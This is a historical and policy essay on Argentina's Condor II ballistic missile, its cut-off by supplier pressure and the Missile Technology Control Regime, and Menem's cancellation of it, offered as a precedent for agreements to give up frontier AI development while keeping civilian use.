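# Argentina's cancelled Condor II missile and its admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime, as a precedent for giving up frontier AI

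## Ballistic missiles, satellite launchers and the Missile Technology Control Regime

In the 1980s the Argentine Air Force developed a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with Egyptian and Iraqi money and European technology. Argentina cancelled it between 1990 and 1993, and in November 1993 joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement whose members restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. South Africa and Brazil joined in 1995 on different terms. South Africa gave up the rocket it had planned to use to launch satellites, while Brazil kept its own. All three countries could hope that membership would improve their relations with the main suppliers of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

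The three bargains are a possible model for an agreement on artificial intelligence. States would give up frontier AI development, meaning the training of models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached. They would keep civilian AI use, meaning the running and adapting of models for ordinary economic, scientific and public purposes. Missile and AI bargains are difficult for the same reason, because the activity a state gives up requires much the same equipment, people and knowledge as the activity it keeps. For rockets, engineers can say fairly exactly how much the two overlap.

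### What a missile and a launcher share

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts. It carries its own oxidiser, so it needs no air, and its motors bring it to a chosen speed and angle. After burnout, when the motors stop, the missile follows a curved path under gravity, like a thrown ball. Longer-range missiles leave the atmosphere and re-enter it at high speed. They usually have two or more stages, each with its own motor, and drop each stage once its fuel is gone so that the next has less weight to push.

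A satellite launcher works in the same way up to burnout. According to MTCR (2017), a US government handbook for export-control officials, the critical differences are the payload and the intended use. A launcher can serve as a ballistic missile if it carries a weapon and uses different guidance algorithms. Many launchers were developed from missiles, and several missiles have been used as launchers.

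*Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow 1993), a study for the Pentagon by the research institute RAND, explains that a missile builder can reuse a satellite launcher's propulsion, guidance, structure and stage separation, along with the machinery for making and launching it. The clearest example is India, where the SLV-3 launcher and the Agni missile, which had a range of 2,500 km, had identical first stages, according to both Indian and foreign reports.

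Ballistic missiles and satellite launchers overlap most closely in their solid-fuel motors. A solid-fuel motor is a case filled with a rubbery mixture of oxidiser, metal powder and a polymer that binds them. Workers mix the ingredients under vacuum, cast the mixture into the case and let it cure. These steps are the same whether the motor will lift a satellite or a warhead. The Argentine Air Force made the Condor II at a plant of this kind at Falda del Carmen, near Córdoba. Solid fuel is also attractive to militaries because the missile leaves the factory already fuelled. The Scud, the Soviet-designed missile most common in the developing world at the time, ran on liquid fuel, and its crew had to fill it shortly before launch, which took time and could warn an enemy.

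Guidance is a less obvious case, because a launcher does not need to be as accurate as a missile. A satellite can use its own motor to correct an error in its orbit, and many satellites work well with an error of more than a kilometre. A missile cannot make such a correction later. Half of all Scuds fired over 300 km would land more than a kilometre from the target, and Chow judged them mostly ineffective for that reason unless they carried nuclear, chemical or biological warheads. He thought launcher guidance could still be useful to a missile designer, because guidance too crude for an American missile could be a clear improvement on a Scud's.

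A ballistic missile has three things that a satellite launcher lacks. The first is a re-entry vehicle, the heat-shielded shell that protects the warhead on its way down (a satellite launcher's payload normally stays in space). The second is the warhead, with the mechanisms that arm and detonate it. The third is a mobile launcher, a long vehicle that carries the missile flat and tilts it upright to fire, whereas crews assemble a satellite launcher at a fixed site. A government that scraps only these three has given up its missile in a real sense, since it has nothing left to fire, but it keeps the motors, the plant and the people, which took the longest to acquire.

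### A 1,000 km shot and a low orbit

A missile's range depends mainly on its speed at burnout. Over flat ground and without air, a projectile fired at the best angle has a range of $R = v^2/g$, where $v$ is its speed and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. A range of 1,000 km therefore requires 3.1 km/s, or about 3.0 km/s after accounting for the Earth's curvature. A satellite in low orbit needs about 7.8 km/s, or 28,000 km/h, according to Universe Today's *Ballistic Trajectory*. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so putting a kilogram in orbit takes nearly seven times as much of it as sending a kilogram 1,000 km.

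The gap is wider still in terms of the rocket that has to do the work. The basic relation, which Fetter (1990), in *A Ballistic Missile Primer*, takes as his starting point, is the rocket equation:

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\left(\frac{M_{lo}}{M_{bo}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed a stage gains, $v_e$ the speed of its exhaust, $M_{lo}$ its mass at lift-off and $M_{bo}$ its mass at burnout. The equation leaves out gravity and air resistance, which make every real case harder. With an exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s, a fair figure for solid fuel, a rocket must weigh 3.3 times as much at lift-off as at burnout to reach 3.0 km/s. That leaves 30 per cent of the initial mass for the casing, the guidance and the payload. To reach 7.8 km/s in one stage, it must weigh about 23 times as much at lift-off as at burnout. That leaves a little over 4 per cent, which is less than the empty casing and nozzle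 of a solid-fuel stage weigh on their own.

Launchers get round this by staging. Each stage adds to the rocket's speed, so three stages that each supply 2.6 km/s can reach orbital speed, and each has to burn only about 65 per cent of the mass it starts with. But the rocket must be very large to carry a small payload, and its stages must separate cleanly and ignite on time.

The Condor II, a missile in the 1,000 km class, would have needed more stages, or much bigger ones, to put even a small satellite into orbit. But its factory and engineers could have helped a launcher programme, since the ability to cast large motors and steer the missile is a good part of what such a programme needs. Launcher work also helps missile builders, because every launcher programme must master staging, which can extend a missile's range. Chow reports a calculation by his RAND colleague Gerald Frost for a mobile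 solid-fuel missile weighing 8,850 kg at lift-off. It would carry a 500 kg warhead 675 km with one stage and 1,000 km with two stages and the same total mass, an increase of almost half.

### Payload against range

The MTCR sets its main threshold at a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. An operator can increase a given rocket's range by reducing its payload, or the reverse.

By the rocket equation, an imaginary single-stage missile with 1,300 kg of propellant, 700 kg of structure, an 800 kg warhead and the same exhaust speed of 2.5 km/s would have a range of about 250 km, below the 300 km threshold. Switching to a 500 kg warhead alone would raise the range to about 350 km, and the missile would then meet both the range and payload thresholds. An owner can also extend the range by adding propellant. Iraq's engineers did both when they turned the 300 km Scud into the 600 km Al-Husayn,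 which first flew in August 1987.

Governments that apply the threshold therefore have to look beyond a rocket's advertised specifications. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the regime's list of controlled items, requires them to take the trade-off between range and payload into account. It defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks on the best trajectory, whatever operating limits the maker or owner has set. The MTCR handbook points out that a small launcher specified only for satellites well under 500 kg may still be able to carry more than 500 kg over 300 km, in which case it meets the threshold just as a missile would. Governments must still judge what another user could do with a rocket, and this depends on design details that a buyer or seller may not want to share.

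### The rules on exports

The regime grew out of American worries about missile programmes in developing countries. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, traces these worries to events between 1978 and 1981: a South Korean missile test, an Iraqi attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy, the flight of India's SLV-3 and a German company's rocket tests in Libya. The Reagan administration raised the matter with its main allies. On 16 April 1987, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States released common guidelines. The restrictions closely followed existing US export rules, so in effect Washington had persuaded six other suppliers to adopt its policy. The regime now has 35 members.

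Ozga also explains the two numbers, citing a Canadian government release. The 500 kg figure was chosen because a country's first nuclear weapons would probably be crude and heavy. The 300 km figure was chosen because most of the regions where someone might use a nuclear missile were at least that far across, and because it was a convenient number on which exporters could agree.

The control list has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. It lists ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles and sounding rockets (smaller rockets that carry instruments to high altitude without reaching orbit) without distinguishing between them. It also covers their main subsystems, such as single stages, large motors, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles, and the factories specially designed to produce any of these.

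The thresholds for subsystems are so low that a country could fall under the strictest rules with equipment a major power would consider primitive. A solid-fuel motor falls into Category I if its total impulse is at least 1.1 million newton-seconds, which takes some 440 kg of propellant at the exhaust speed used above. A guidance set falls into it if half of all shots would land within 10 km of the target, ten times the Scud's miss distance, at a range of 300 km.

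Category II covers less sensitive, mostly dual-use goods, such as propellant ingredients, vacuum mixers, stage-separation mechanisms, gyroscopes and test stands. It now also includes complete rockets that can reach 300 km, regardless of payload. Both categories cover know-how, including blueprints, training and consulting, but exclude basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain.

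When an exporter applies for a licence, officials weigh Category II items case by case. The MTCR's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) set "a strong presumption to deny such transfers" for Category I items, whatever the purpose. A member may make an exception only on rare occasions. The receiving government must then give binding assurances, and the supplying government must itself take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose.

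Members have agreed not to authorise exports of factories for Category I items until further notice. In its published answers to common questions, the MTCR describes this as the only absolute prohibition in the guidelines. The rule is stricter for factories than for missiles because a factory lets its owner keep making more. The ban also made an existing plant more valuable to a country in Argentina's position, because if it dismantled the plant and later changed its mind, no member that kept to the rules could sell it another.

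The 1987 guidelines dealt only with nuclear weapons. The new guidelines, which took effect on 7 January 1993, ten months before Argentina's admission, also covered chemical and biological weapons. This made the 500 kg and 300 km threshold less useful, because much smaller rockets can carry chemical and biological warheads. The members therefore added a second test, based on the buyer's intentions rather than the rocket's capability. A government should presume against exporting any missile, listed or not, if it judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction.

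### The clause on space programmes

For a country that wants satellites, one sentence near the start of the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* matters more than the lists. In the current version, which keeps the 1993 wording, the rules are "not designed to impede national space programs" or international cooperation in them, but only "as long as such programs could not contribute to delivery systems" for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The 1987 condition mentioned only nuclear delivery systems.

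The key words are "could not". A government may sincerely want only weather satellites, but its launcher could still contribute to a missile. On its website, the MTCR describes launcher technology as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, so very few launcher programmes can meet the condition. Read strictly, the clause protects satellites, ground stations, scientific instruments and the purchase of launches from someone else. Launchers stay in Category I, under the presumption of denial.

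Members did not always read the regime's rules strictly. According to Chow, France, Germany and Belgium once believed they could assist other countries' launch programmes without harming the regime's purpose, while the United States restricted such transfers. It remained in dispute whether inspectors could keep a launcher programme from contributing to a missile programme, and Chow firmly believed they could not.

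The clause is also limited because the guidelines govern only exports. They do not stop a member from building its own launchers or missiles, and the United States and France had both. So when a country with a half-finished launcher applied to join, the guidelines did not determine whether it could keep the launcher. The existing members had to decide, and US policy on newcomers' launchers mattered most.

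### Admission, and what a member may expect

Admission requires the consent of every member. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members tend to consider whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, has shown a lasting commitment to them, and enforces export controls that have a basis in law. Teams from four member states visit the candidate's capital. The regime has no observer status, but any state may announce that it will follow the guidelines without joining.

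That list does not require a candidate to destroy a missile or abandon a launcher. But "commitment" is broad enough to include such a demand, and any member can insist on it, since one objection is enough to keep a candidate out. Ozga, writing months after Argentina's admission, adds that members decided case by case and in confidence, that they looked at a candidate's record on proliferation, and that the backing of an influential member helped. The conditions for entry were therefore negotiable, and members could demand more of one country than of another with similar rockets.

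The regime has no provisions for verifying that a member has given up a missile programme in return for admission. Members with doubts about one another consult bilaterally. The regime is not a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It has no secretariat, only a contact point in the French foreign ministry that circulates papers. Any inspection of the Condor II's remains therefore had to take place under some other arrangement.

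On paper, membership did not entitle a state to technology from another member or oblige anyone to supply it. Members have explicitly affirmed this, according to the MTCR's account of trade among them. The guidelines treat a sale to a member the same as a sale to an outsider. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) repeated the point in its guide, *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, some years after that country's own admission, so the newcomers almost certainly understood it, at least by then.

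Ozga found that applicants expected membership to ease their access to dual-use goods, and she thought they were partly right. American law still required assurances about end use from every buyer of controlled items except Canada. Other members, however, tended to assume that a country inside the regime shared their concerns and was unlikely to misuse what it bought, so they were readier to sell to it. Under a 1990 US law, sanctions also followed when one state outside the regime transferred controlled goods to another, and joining took a country out of that position. Washington had invoked the law six times by the time Ozga wrote. But a government that gave up a missile in the hope of buying space technology had no rule to appeal to if the sellers still refused.

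## What the Condor II was and how its parts and money were cut off

When the MTCR's seven founding members released their guidelines in April 1987, Argentina already had a motor plant at Falda del Carmen, a contract to supply Egypt, and a network of European companies working on the Condor II. By the end of 1989, the missile still had no working guidance system, Egypt had left the project, Iraq had stopped paying for the Argentine work, and Consen, the Swiss-based group that managed the project, was bankrupt.

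### From weather rocket to ballistic missile

Argentina had launched small sounding rockets since the 1960s, some with NASA or French partners. The Rigel of 1967 lifted 29 kg to 300 km, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), which draws on press reports, books and declassified documents. The national space commission could not have moved from these rockets to a large missile without foreign technology.

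Argentina's armed forces seized power in March 1976. Foreign governments became reluctant to sell them weapons, and in 1978 the country came close to war with Chile over the Beagle Channel. On 10 August 1979 the head of the Air Force, Omar Graffigna, signed a secret "Satellite Development Plan", which became the plan for the Condor. The West German aerospace company Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB) worked on the first version, the Condor I, as a weather research rocket. The weather research was allegedly a cover that let missile technicians enter the country without raising suspicion. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Overview* describes the Condor I as a single-stage missile able to deliver 400 kg over 150 km, below both thresholds the MTCR later set.

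Graffigna also asked a small group of scientists and technicians whether Argentina could build a nuclear warhead for a medium-range missile. After two years they concluded that the Air Force could not get the enriched uranium or plutonium, and it turned to conventional warheads.

Defeat in the Falklands in June 1982 made the Air Force more ambitious. France had stopped arms sales early in the war, which left Argentina with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole conflict, and Argentine pilots were poorly prepared to operate more than 400 miles out to sea. Afterwards some fifty Air Force veterans spent 70 days at the Air War College drawing up a ten-year plan, and the Condor II was one of its four main projects. Three of them, Teodoro Waldner, Ernesto Crespo and José Juliá, later headed the Air Force in succession from December 1983. They wanted a missile that could hit the islands from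 the mainland.

Iraq agreed in 1984 to join the Condor II project on condition that the new missile flew at least five times as far as the Condor I. That meant a range of about 750 km, enough to reach Tehran or Tel Aviv.

### The design

The resulting missile had two stages and a planned range of about 1,000 km. The Federation of American Scientists' *Badr-2000*, named after the missile's Egyptian and Iraqi name, lists a length of 10.3 m, a diameter of 0.8 m and a weight of about 4,800 kg. It gives the payload as 350 kg, while most other accounts give about 500 kg. The difference hardly matters for export controls, because a missile can carry a heavier payload over a shorter range.

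The Condor II's published weight is harder to accept, since it is little more than half the weight of the two-stage missile in the RAND calculation described earlier, which had the same range and a 500 kg warhead. Either the published weight is too low, or the Condor II's designers were counting on lighter casings and better propellant than RAND assumed.

Accounts also differ on whether the second stage burned solid or liquid fuel, probably because the design changed. Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst whose 2000 lecture the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarises, said the original plan combined a solid-fuel first stage with a liquid-fuel second stage based on an engine from the European Ariane launcher. Iraq preferred solid fuel in both, which made the second stage harder to stop. A liquid-fuel engine stops when its valves close, so the guidance computer can end the burn at exactly the right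 speed. A solid-fuel motor burns until its propellant is gone, unless it has a way to end its thrust early, such as ports that blow open to release the pressure. Hardin said the change made the missile much more expensive and slower to develop, because the engineers had to design or buy this technology and a new way of separating the stages, then test both in flight.

The Condor II was meant to be accurate to about a thousandth of its range, or 1 km at full range. A Scud missed by about the same distance at less than a third of that range, so the Condor II needed far better guidance. The accuracy figure comes from an internal memo of April 1984 by the American company Honeywell, which had a contract to study fuel-air explosives for Egypt's missile. These explosives spread a cloud of fuel and then ignite it. According to the memo, the targets would be cities, ports, oil refineries and air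 bases.

Argentine officials nevertheless described the project as a satellite launcher. The engineers did discuss a version with a liquid-fuel third stage for launching small satellites. In October 1989 Juliá said that the Air Force had planned the Condor as a launcher, and that with a different trajectory and load it could "carry anything", including a nuclear warhead.

### Who paid and who supplied

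The three governments divided the work, each contributing something the others lacked. Argentina had a plant and contacts with European engineers from its work on the Condor I. Iraq had oil money, but would have attracted attention as a buyer. Egypt was on good terms with the United States and could buy for the other two. The table's list of European companies comes mainly from an internal Consen document of June 1987, which the journalist Alan Friedman summarised in the *Financial Times*.

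| Participant | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Argentine Air Force | Plant, solid-fuel motors, assembly and testing |
| Egypt | Contracts and purchasing, partly on Iraq's behalf |
| Iraq | Just over three-quarters of the funding |
| Consen (Switzerland) | Technical management and recruitment of suppliers |
| MBB (West Germany) | Guidance systems and general missile know-how |
| SNIA-BPD (Italy), a subsidiary of Fiat | Rocket motors and solid fuel |
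| Sagem (France) | Inertial navigation, which tracks the missile's own movements |
| MAN (West Germany) | Vehicles to carry, raise and launch the missile |

In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation that also represented Iraq signed an agreement in Buenos Aires to develop the missile. The project was reportedly worth $3.2 billion. Egypt and Iraq were each to receive 200 missiles and the factories to make more. Saudi Arabia reportedly put another $1 billion into Swiss banks. On 9 April 1985 President Raúl Alfonsín, who had won the election that ended military rule, approved the Egyptian contracts in secret decree 604, which his economy, foreign and defence ministers also signed. Argentina was to deliver 44 motors and four test motors to Egypt, but shipped only 12 between 1985 and 1988.

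Consen hired more than ten of MBB's senior missile experts and used MBB's offices. MBB said it had left the project in 1985, once it realised that the purpose was military, but it admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the Condor II as late as 1987. Fiat denied that SNIA-BPD had worked on the Condor II at all. The June 1987 document is evidence against both companies, but it lists what Consen expected from each supplier and does not prove that the goods arrived.

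Some of the trade was legal at the time. In 1983, for example, SNIA-BPD's parent company sold Argentina three American-made vertical mixers for preparing solid propellant. Vacuum mixers of this general kind later appeared on the MTCR's list.

The mixers went to Falda del Carmen, where a German-Austrian company, BOWAS, had begun building in 1979. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Facilities* describes the site as a series of reinforced bunkers in the Sierra Chica mountains, equipped for designing and manufacturing ballistic missiles. Sources give completion dates from 1983 to 1986, probably because sections of the site came into use at different times. About 150 German, French and Italian scientists arrived in early 1986.

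On 13 August 1987, four months after the MTCR guidelines appeared, Alfonsín signed secret decree 1315. It let the Condor continue, approved a state-backed company called INTESA to work on it, and accepted moving missile production from abroad to Argentina. The timing suggests that his government expected exports from Europe to get harder and wanted the work done at home, though it may simply have wanted a missile industry. A German manager then ran the plant until 1990.

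Alfonsín inherited the project from the generals and had reasons to keep it. It brought in foreign money and Western European technology, and on a visit to the plant in late 1987 he reportedly said "it looks like we are in a developed country". He also needed the Air Force's support. Army officers rebelled against his government three times in 1987 and 1988, and during the second revolt Air Force planes flew over the rebels' positions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that the Air Force may have supported him in return for his backing of the Condor, but it offers no direct evidence of a deal.

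### How far the missile got

Argentina had reportedly built five prototypes at Falda del Carmen by April 1990, but they were not finished missiles. In September 1989 Juliá told American officials that Argentina had a solid-fuel motor and an airframe but no guidance system, and that work on guidance had stopped months earlier for lack of money. He had an interest in making the missile seem harmless, but the CIA's *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments* (1990), a top-secret assessment since released in part, also found that setbacks in guidance and control had kept Argentina from making a first flight test. In late 1988 the engineers could not program the link between the guidance system, which works out the missile's course, and the control system, which steers it.

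Several reports of flights seem to contradict this. The Nuclear Threat Initiative overview mentions a "dummy flight test" in 1988 that revealed serious technical problems, but concludes that the programme ended without a flight test of the missile. Both statements can be true if, as the name implies, the dummy carried ballast or inert parts instead of a working stage or guidance set. Crespo had wanted a public launch that August on the Patagonian coast, with Alfonsín and the American ambassador as guests, but had to call it off under pressure from Washington and Argentina's foreign ministry.

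A report of a 504 km flight in Patagonia in March 1989 is less well supported, as it comes from one Argentine newspaper, *Página 12*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt Missile Chronology* (2009) records the flight as a success, but the organisation's Argentine chronology cites the same press summary and says the newspaper reported only that a test was planned. A Brazilian newspaper later reported a successful test in April 1989, but a senior Air Force officer told the Argentine scholar Anabella Busso that the Condor II had never flown.

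The last report is of a single stage flying more than 160 km from the Chamical range in north-western Argentina. The Argentine chronology dates the flight to July 1990 but cites a news report of 21 April 1990, so the flight must have been earlier if the citation is right. The distance is close to the Condor I's planned range. Such a flight could show that a motor worked, but not that two stages would separate, that the second would ignite in flight, or that the guidance system could steer the missile to a target 1,000 km away.

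On this evidence, Argentina could make large solid-fuel motors and airframes but did not have a usable missile. It had bought the guidance system, the least mature part, from abroad, so the project was vulnerable when the suppliers withdrew.

### Pressure on the suppliers

British, Israeli and American intelligence agencies knew about the Condor II by 1984, and Margaret Thatcher began to press the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, to end German involvement. The early pressure mostly moved the work elsewhere. In June 1985 an MBB director told the Argentine general in charge of the project that his company could not continue because of political pressure at home and abroad, but he offered in the same meeting to relocate the project outside Germany with a group of MBB's experts. In early 1988 Consen began to channel technology through a second office in Monaco, where regulation was loose.

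The United States had more leverage in Italy because SNIA-BPD, which made the solid-fuel boosters for Ariane, wanted American rocket technology and contracts under the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Washington barred the company from receiving American missile technology because of its work on the Condor. Italian officials also found four stabilising fins for the missile, which the government had destroyed under American pressure. Italy had satisfied the Americans by April 1988, and the exports resumed. A deciding factor was reportedly unrelated to SNIA-BPD's conduct, namely the discovery that China had sold much larger missiles to Saudi Arabia.

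Even a part as small as a fin could hold up the Condor. Italian production of the fins never recovered, and at the end of 1988 the project's managers decided to make them at Falda del Carmen instead. Argentina could replace the fins this way, but it had no comparable substitute for French navigation equipment or German guidance engineers.

At their first plenary meeting, in Rome on 8 and 9 September 1988, the MTCR's members named the Condor II a "project of concern" and agreed to give priority to blocking it through export controls and diplomacy. Each government then had to act under its own laws. In October 1988 American officials stopped a sale of vertical mixers to Iraq, the same type of machine that Argentina had bought without difficulty five years earlier.

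West Germany moved more slowly. In April 1989 investigators raided the offices of Transtechnica, an MBB subsidiary suspected of working on the missile, and the American vice-president, Dan Quayle, said the United States had pressed West Germany to curb German companies' role in it. The defence minister promised an inquiry, but another German minister said MBB had done nothing illegal. MBB was partly publicly owned, which put the federal government in an awkward position. In Italy, police detained nine former SNIA technicians in July 1989, and prosecutors charged them with illegally selling missile parts to Argentina, Egypt and Iraq.

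Some people also used illegal methods to disrupt the project. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of Consen's director, Ekkehard Schrotz, and the next month an intruder searched the group's files in Zug. Later that year a bomb exploded in front of a truck due to take German and Italian technicians to a missile plant in Egypt. Press reports blamed Israeli intelligence for the attacks, though a little-known pro-Iranian group claimed responsibility for the car bomb. The published record does not show how many engineers left because of the attacks.

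### The Helmy case

The most damaging legal case began on 24 June 1988, when customs agents at an American airport stopped a box containing about 195 kg of carbon-based material that was about to go onto an Egyptian military transport aircraft. Missile makers use this material for nozzles and nose cones because it resists great heat. The agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket propulsion specialist with American citizenship; his wife; James Huffman, an American buyer; and Hussam Yossef, an Egyptian colonel who had directed the operation from Salzburg. An Egyptian air force officer who had arranged the shipments had diplomatic immunity and went home.

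According to the court papers, Helmy passed specifications to Huffman, who ordered from ordinary American suppliers, and a company in the Consen group provided the money. One supplier received an order for cone-shaped parts that had to withstand 1,400 °C for a minute, a requirement that a customs agent said made sense only for re-entry into the atmosphere.

Huffman also admitted shipping about 16 tonnes of a polymer used as the binder in solid propellant. Binder usually makes up a little over a tenth of the propellant, so this would have been enough for more than 100 tonnes, or roughly thirty missiles of the Condor II's published weight. That amount suggests preparations for production, although Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had told the *Washington Post* that the affair concerned no more than twenty carbon plates.

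Helmy pleaded guilty on 9 June 1989 and agreed to cooperate with the investigation. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative overview dates the plea to 1991, but news agency reports from the time put it in 1989.) In December a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, and Huffman received 41 months.

In wiretapped conversations, the smugglers had spoken of "the minister", and Helmy's lawyers said that Egypt's defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, had recruited him. Mubarak removed Abu Ghazala on 15 April 1989. One report in a trade newsletter attributed the dismissal to Israeli pressure on Washington, and another in the same newsletter attributed it to problems with the missile.

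Owen Sirrs, a historian of Middle Eastern missile programmes, concludes that the indictments essentially "broke up the Condor II network". The US Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in September 1989 that completion of the missile would be doubtful without Helmy's purchases, but it was writing for the prosecutors, who had reason to want his role to look important. Helmy bought heat-resistant material and fuel ingredients, so his arrest does not explain the trouble with guidance. But the arrest made Egypt's part in the project public, which made it much harder for Mubarak to continue.

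### Egypt, Iraq and Consen leave the project

The date of Egypt's exit is uncertain. Mubarak said in October 1989 that Egypt had left in 1988, and one Argentine account gives the same year and reports that Egypt had run out of money. Another account puts the end in September 1989. That month an American official told Congress that he understood Egypt had ended its cooperation. A gradual withdrawal would fit all of these accounts. Egypt had already threatened to cut its payments when Consen fell behind schedule, and in June 1989 Western officials reported that Egypt's military agreement with Iraq had collapsed over the missile. They said Iraq believed it was paying twice for the same development work. An engineer who had worked at both countries' plants said the Iraqis also thought Egyptian safety standards were so low that the fuel might explode.

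By 1987 or early 1988 Iraq was already unhappy with the slow pace and suspected its partners of diverting part of its money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After delays to its original order, it signed a new contract in 1987 for only 17 complete missiles and their ground equipment, but received none of the missiles. It ended its contracts in late 1988. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the withdrawal of Iraqi funds to 1989 and links it to lower oil prices and the end of the war with Iran, both of which had strained Iraq's resources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Missile Programs* adds that Iraq's own missile programme was by then doing well. Iraq had fired extended-range Scuds at Iranian cities during the war, though they were much less advanced than the Condor II.

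From the beginning of 1989, Iraq tried to complete the Condor II at home under the name Project 395, buying directly from many of Consen's former contractors. Some materials and equipment still reached Iraq in 1989 and 1990. The cut-off was therefore much more effective against Argentina, which had lost its paying customers, than against Iraq, which still had money.

Consen filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland on 30 June 1989. The Defense Intelligence Agency later explained that the plants in Argentina, Egypt and Iraq had relied heavily on Western technology from Consen's companies, which in turn needed the three countries' orders to survive. Once Egypt and Iraq stopped paying, the group had little income, and when it failed, Argentina lost the managers who had held the supply network together.

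American officials gave the MTCR much of the credit for delaying the missile. One told the Senate in May 1989 that it was behind schedule because of the regime. The CIA said that international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties had together nearly halted the project in Argentina and Egypt by July 1989. The CIA's explanation seems the better one, if the partners' quarrels over money are added to it. The regime was only two years old, and Iraq began complaining about delays within months of its founding, so some of the trouble must have come from the difficulty of the engineering.

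### Finishing alone, or through Iraq

The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimated that Argentina would have had to spend at least $6.6 billion to continue without its partners. This is about twice the reported value of the whole 1984 agreement, so it may include costs beyond development, such as production, and is best treated as an order of magnitude. Argentina could not have afforded even half that sum. In 1989 it owed foreign creditors more than $60 billion, was billions of dollars behind on its payments, and had inflation of at least 40 per cent a month. When Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in July 1989, he inherited a plant, a skilled workforce and some unguided prototypes, but no obvious way to pay for the rest of the programme.

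Argentina's defence minister announced in April 1990 that the government had frozen the project, but the CIA still wrote in a mid-1990 assessment of a "growing concern" that Argentina and Egypt would continue the work through Iraq. Iraq's production facilities were similar to Argentina's and almost identical to Egypt's, so engineers from both countries could train there, go home and start production with little or no warning. The CIA expected Iraq to be the first of the three to build the missile, in the early 1990s if foreign help continued and in the middle or late 1990s if it stopped.

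The forecast became obsolete when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and came under a United Nations embargo. UN inspectors later concluded that Iraq had built sophisticated facilities for making the first stage but had never produced a complete missile. They also believed it had acquired no guidance, control or launcher technology. Iraq had thus stalled at much the same point as Argentina, able to make the motors but without a way to guide the missile.

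## Why the Menem government cancelled the missile

Carlos Menem's government inherited a missile it could not afford to finish, but took almost two years to give it up. Accounts of the Condor II date its cancellation to April 1990, July 1990, October 1990 or May 1991, and each date marks a different decision. The government announced that work had stopped, dissolved the company that held the contracts, gave the American president its word, and finally published a decree that took the missile away from the Air Force. These steps may have had different causes, since a lack of money can force a government to stop work on a missile but does not force it to promise never to resume.

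### The threat of September 1989

Menem took both sides on the Condor before he became president. In April 1989, during the election campaign, he called it a peaceful project and supported continuing it. Shortly before his inauguration in July, he told the newspaper *La Nación* that Argentina had neither the political capacity nor the international standing to sustain such a missile.

Menem's foreign minister, Domingo Cavallo, was a Harvard-trained economist who wanted close relations with the United States. *El proyecto del misil Cóndor II y la política espacial argentina* (Blinder, 2022), which relies heavily on interviews with participants, gives Cavallo's account of his first official visit to Washington. The Secretary of State, James Baker, read him a memorandum about the missile and its Iraqi customer. When Cavallo asked for American help with Britain over the Falklands, Baker replied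 that the Condor was one of the obstacles. Cavallo said Argentina's debt was not yet on the agenda.

Later that month, on 27 September, George Bush met Menem for 45 minutes and urged him to suspend the missile. During the same visit, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Pentagon official Nancy Doran told the head of the Air Force, José Juliá, that Argentina would receive no American credits or assistance unless the programme ended. Menem nevertheless told reporters in Washington that he would continue it. "We are not developing it for war, we can develop it for peace," he said, adding that the great powers used the same argument.

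Cavallo's memoir describes the meeting with Bush differently, with Menem telling Bush without hesitating that he has already ordered the cancellation. Menem may well have said one thing to Bush and another to the press. According to an American military intelligence report of that December, Menem ordered the project dropped in October, but many signs over the next two months indicated that nobody had obeyed. Cavallo's memoir also suggests why Menem defended the missile in public. Menem had assured Juliá that he would cancel it only in return for something useful to Argentina, and Juliá hoped that the United States would buy the Pampa, an Argentine jet trainer. Menem would have had less to bargain with if he had already written off the missile in public.

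### A freeze, a secret decree and a promise

The defence minister, Humberto Romero, made the first official announcement on 21 April 1990, when he said the project was frozen because of "a political decision and lack of funds". Four days later Menem said that work had stopped "some time ago" for lack of resources, but he admitted that he also wanted to avoid a confrontation with the United States and other countries. His government hoped the freeze would help Argentina sell aircraft in the American market.

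The announcement did not change the plant, the staff or the contracts, and officials in Washington had heard similar assurances before. In May, Juliá told Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department that the project had died. Bartholomew answered that it had "died many times, but still it continues dying".

Decree 1373, which Menem signed on 20 July 1990, went further by dissolving INTESA, the company that Raúl Alfonsín had approved in 1987, and rescinding its contracts to develop and export missile technology. This could end Argentina's business with foreign customers, but the decree was secret, so it could not reassure anyone who did not know about it. It also left the missile under military control. Falda del Carmen went to the chief of the armed forces' general staff, and the rest of the programme went to the national space commission, whose president was an Air Force commodore.

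Iraq invaded Kuwait two weeks later, and the old partnership with Baghdad seriously embarrassed a government that was about to send two warships to the coalition against Iraq. In late August, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Menem cancelled the contract with the bankrupt Consen group and forbade anyone to move missile production equipment within Argentina. In September, Cavallo showed an opposition congressman the secret 1987 decree as proof that Iraq had taken part in the project.

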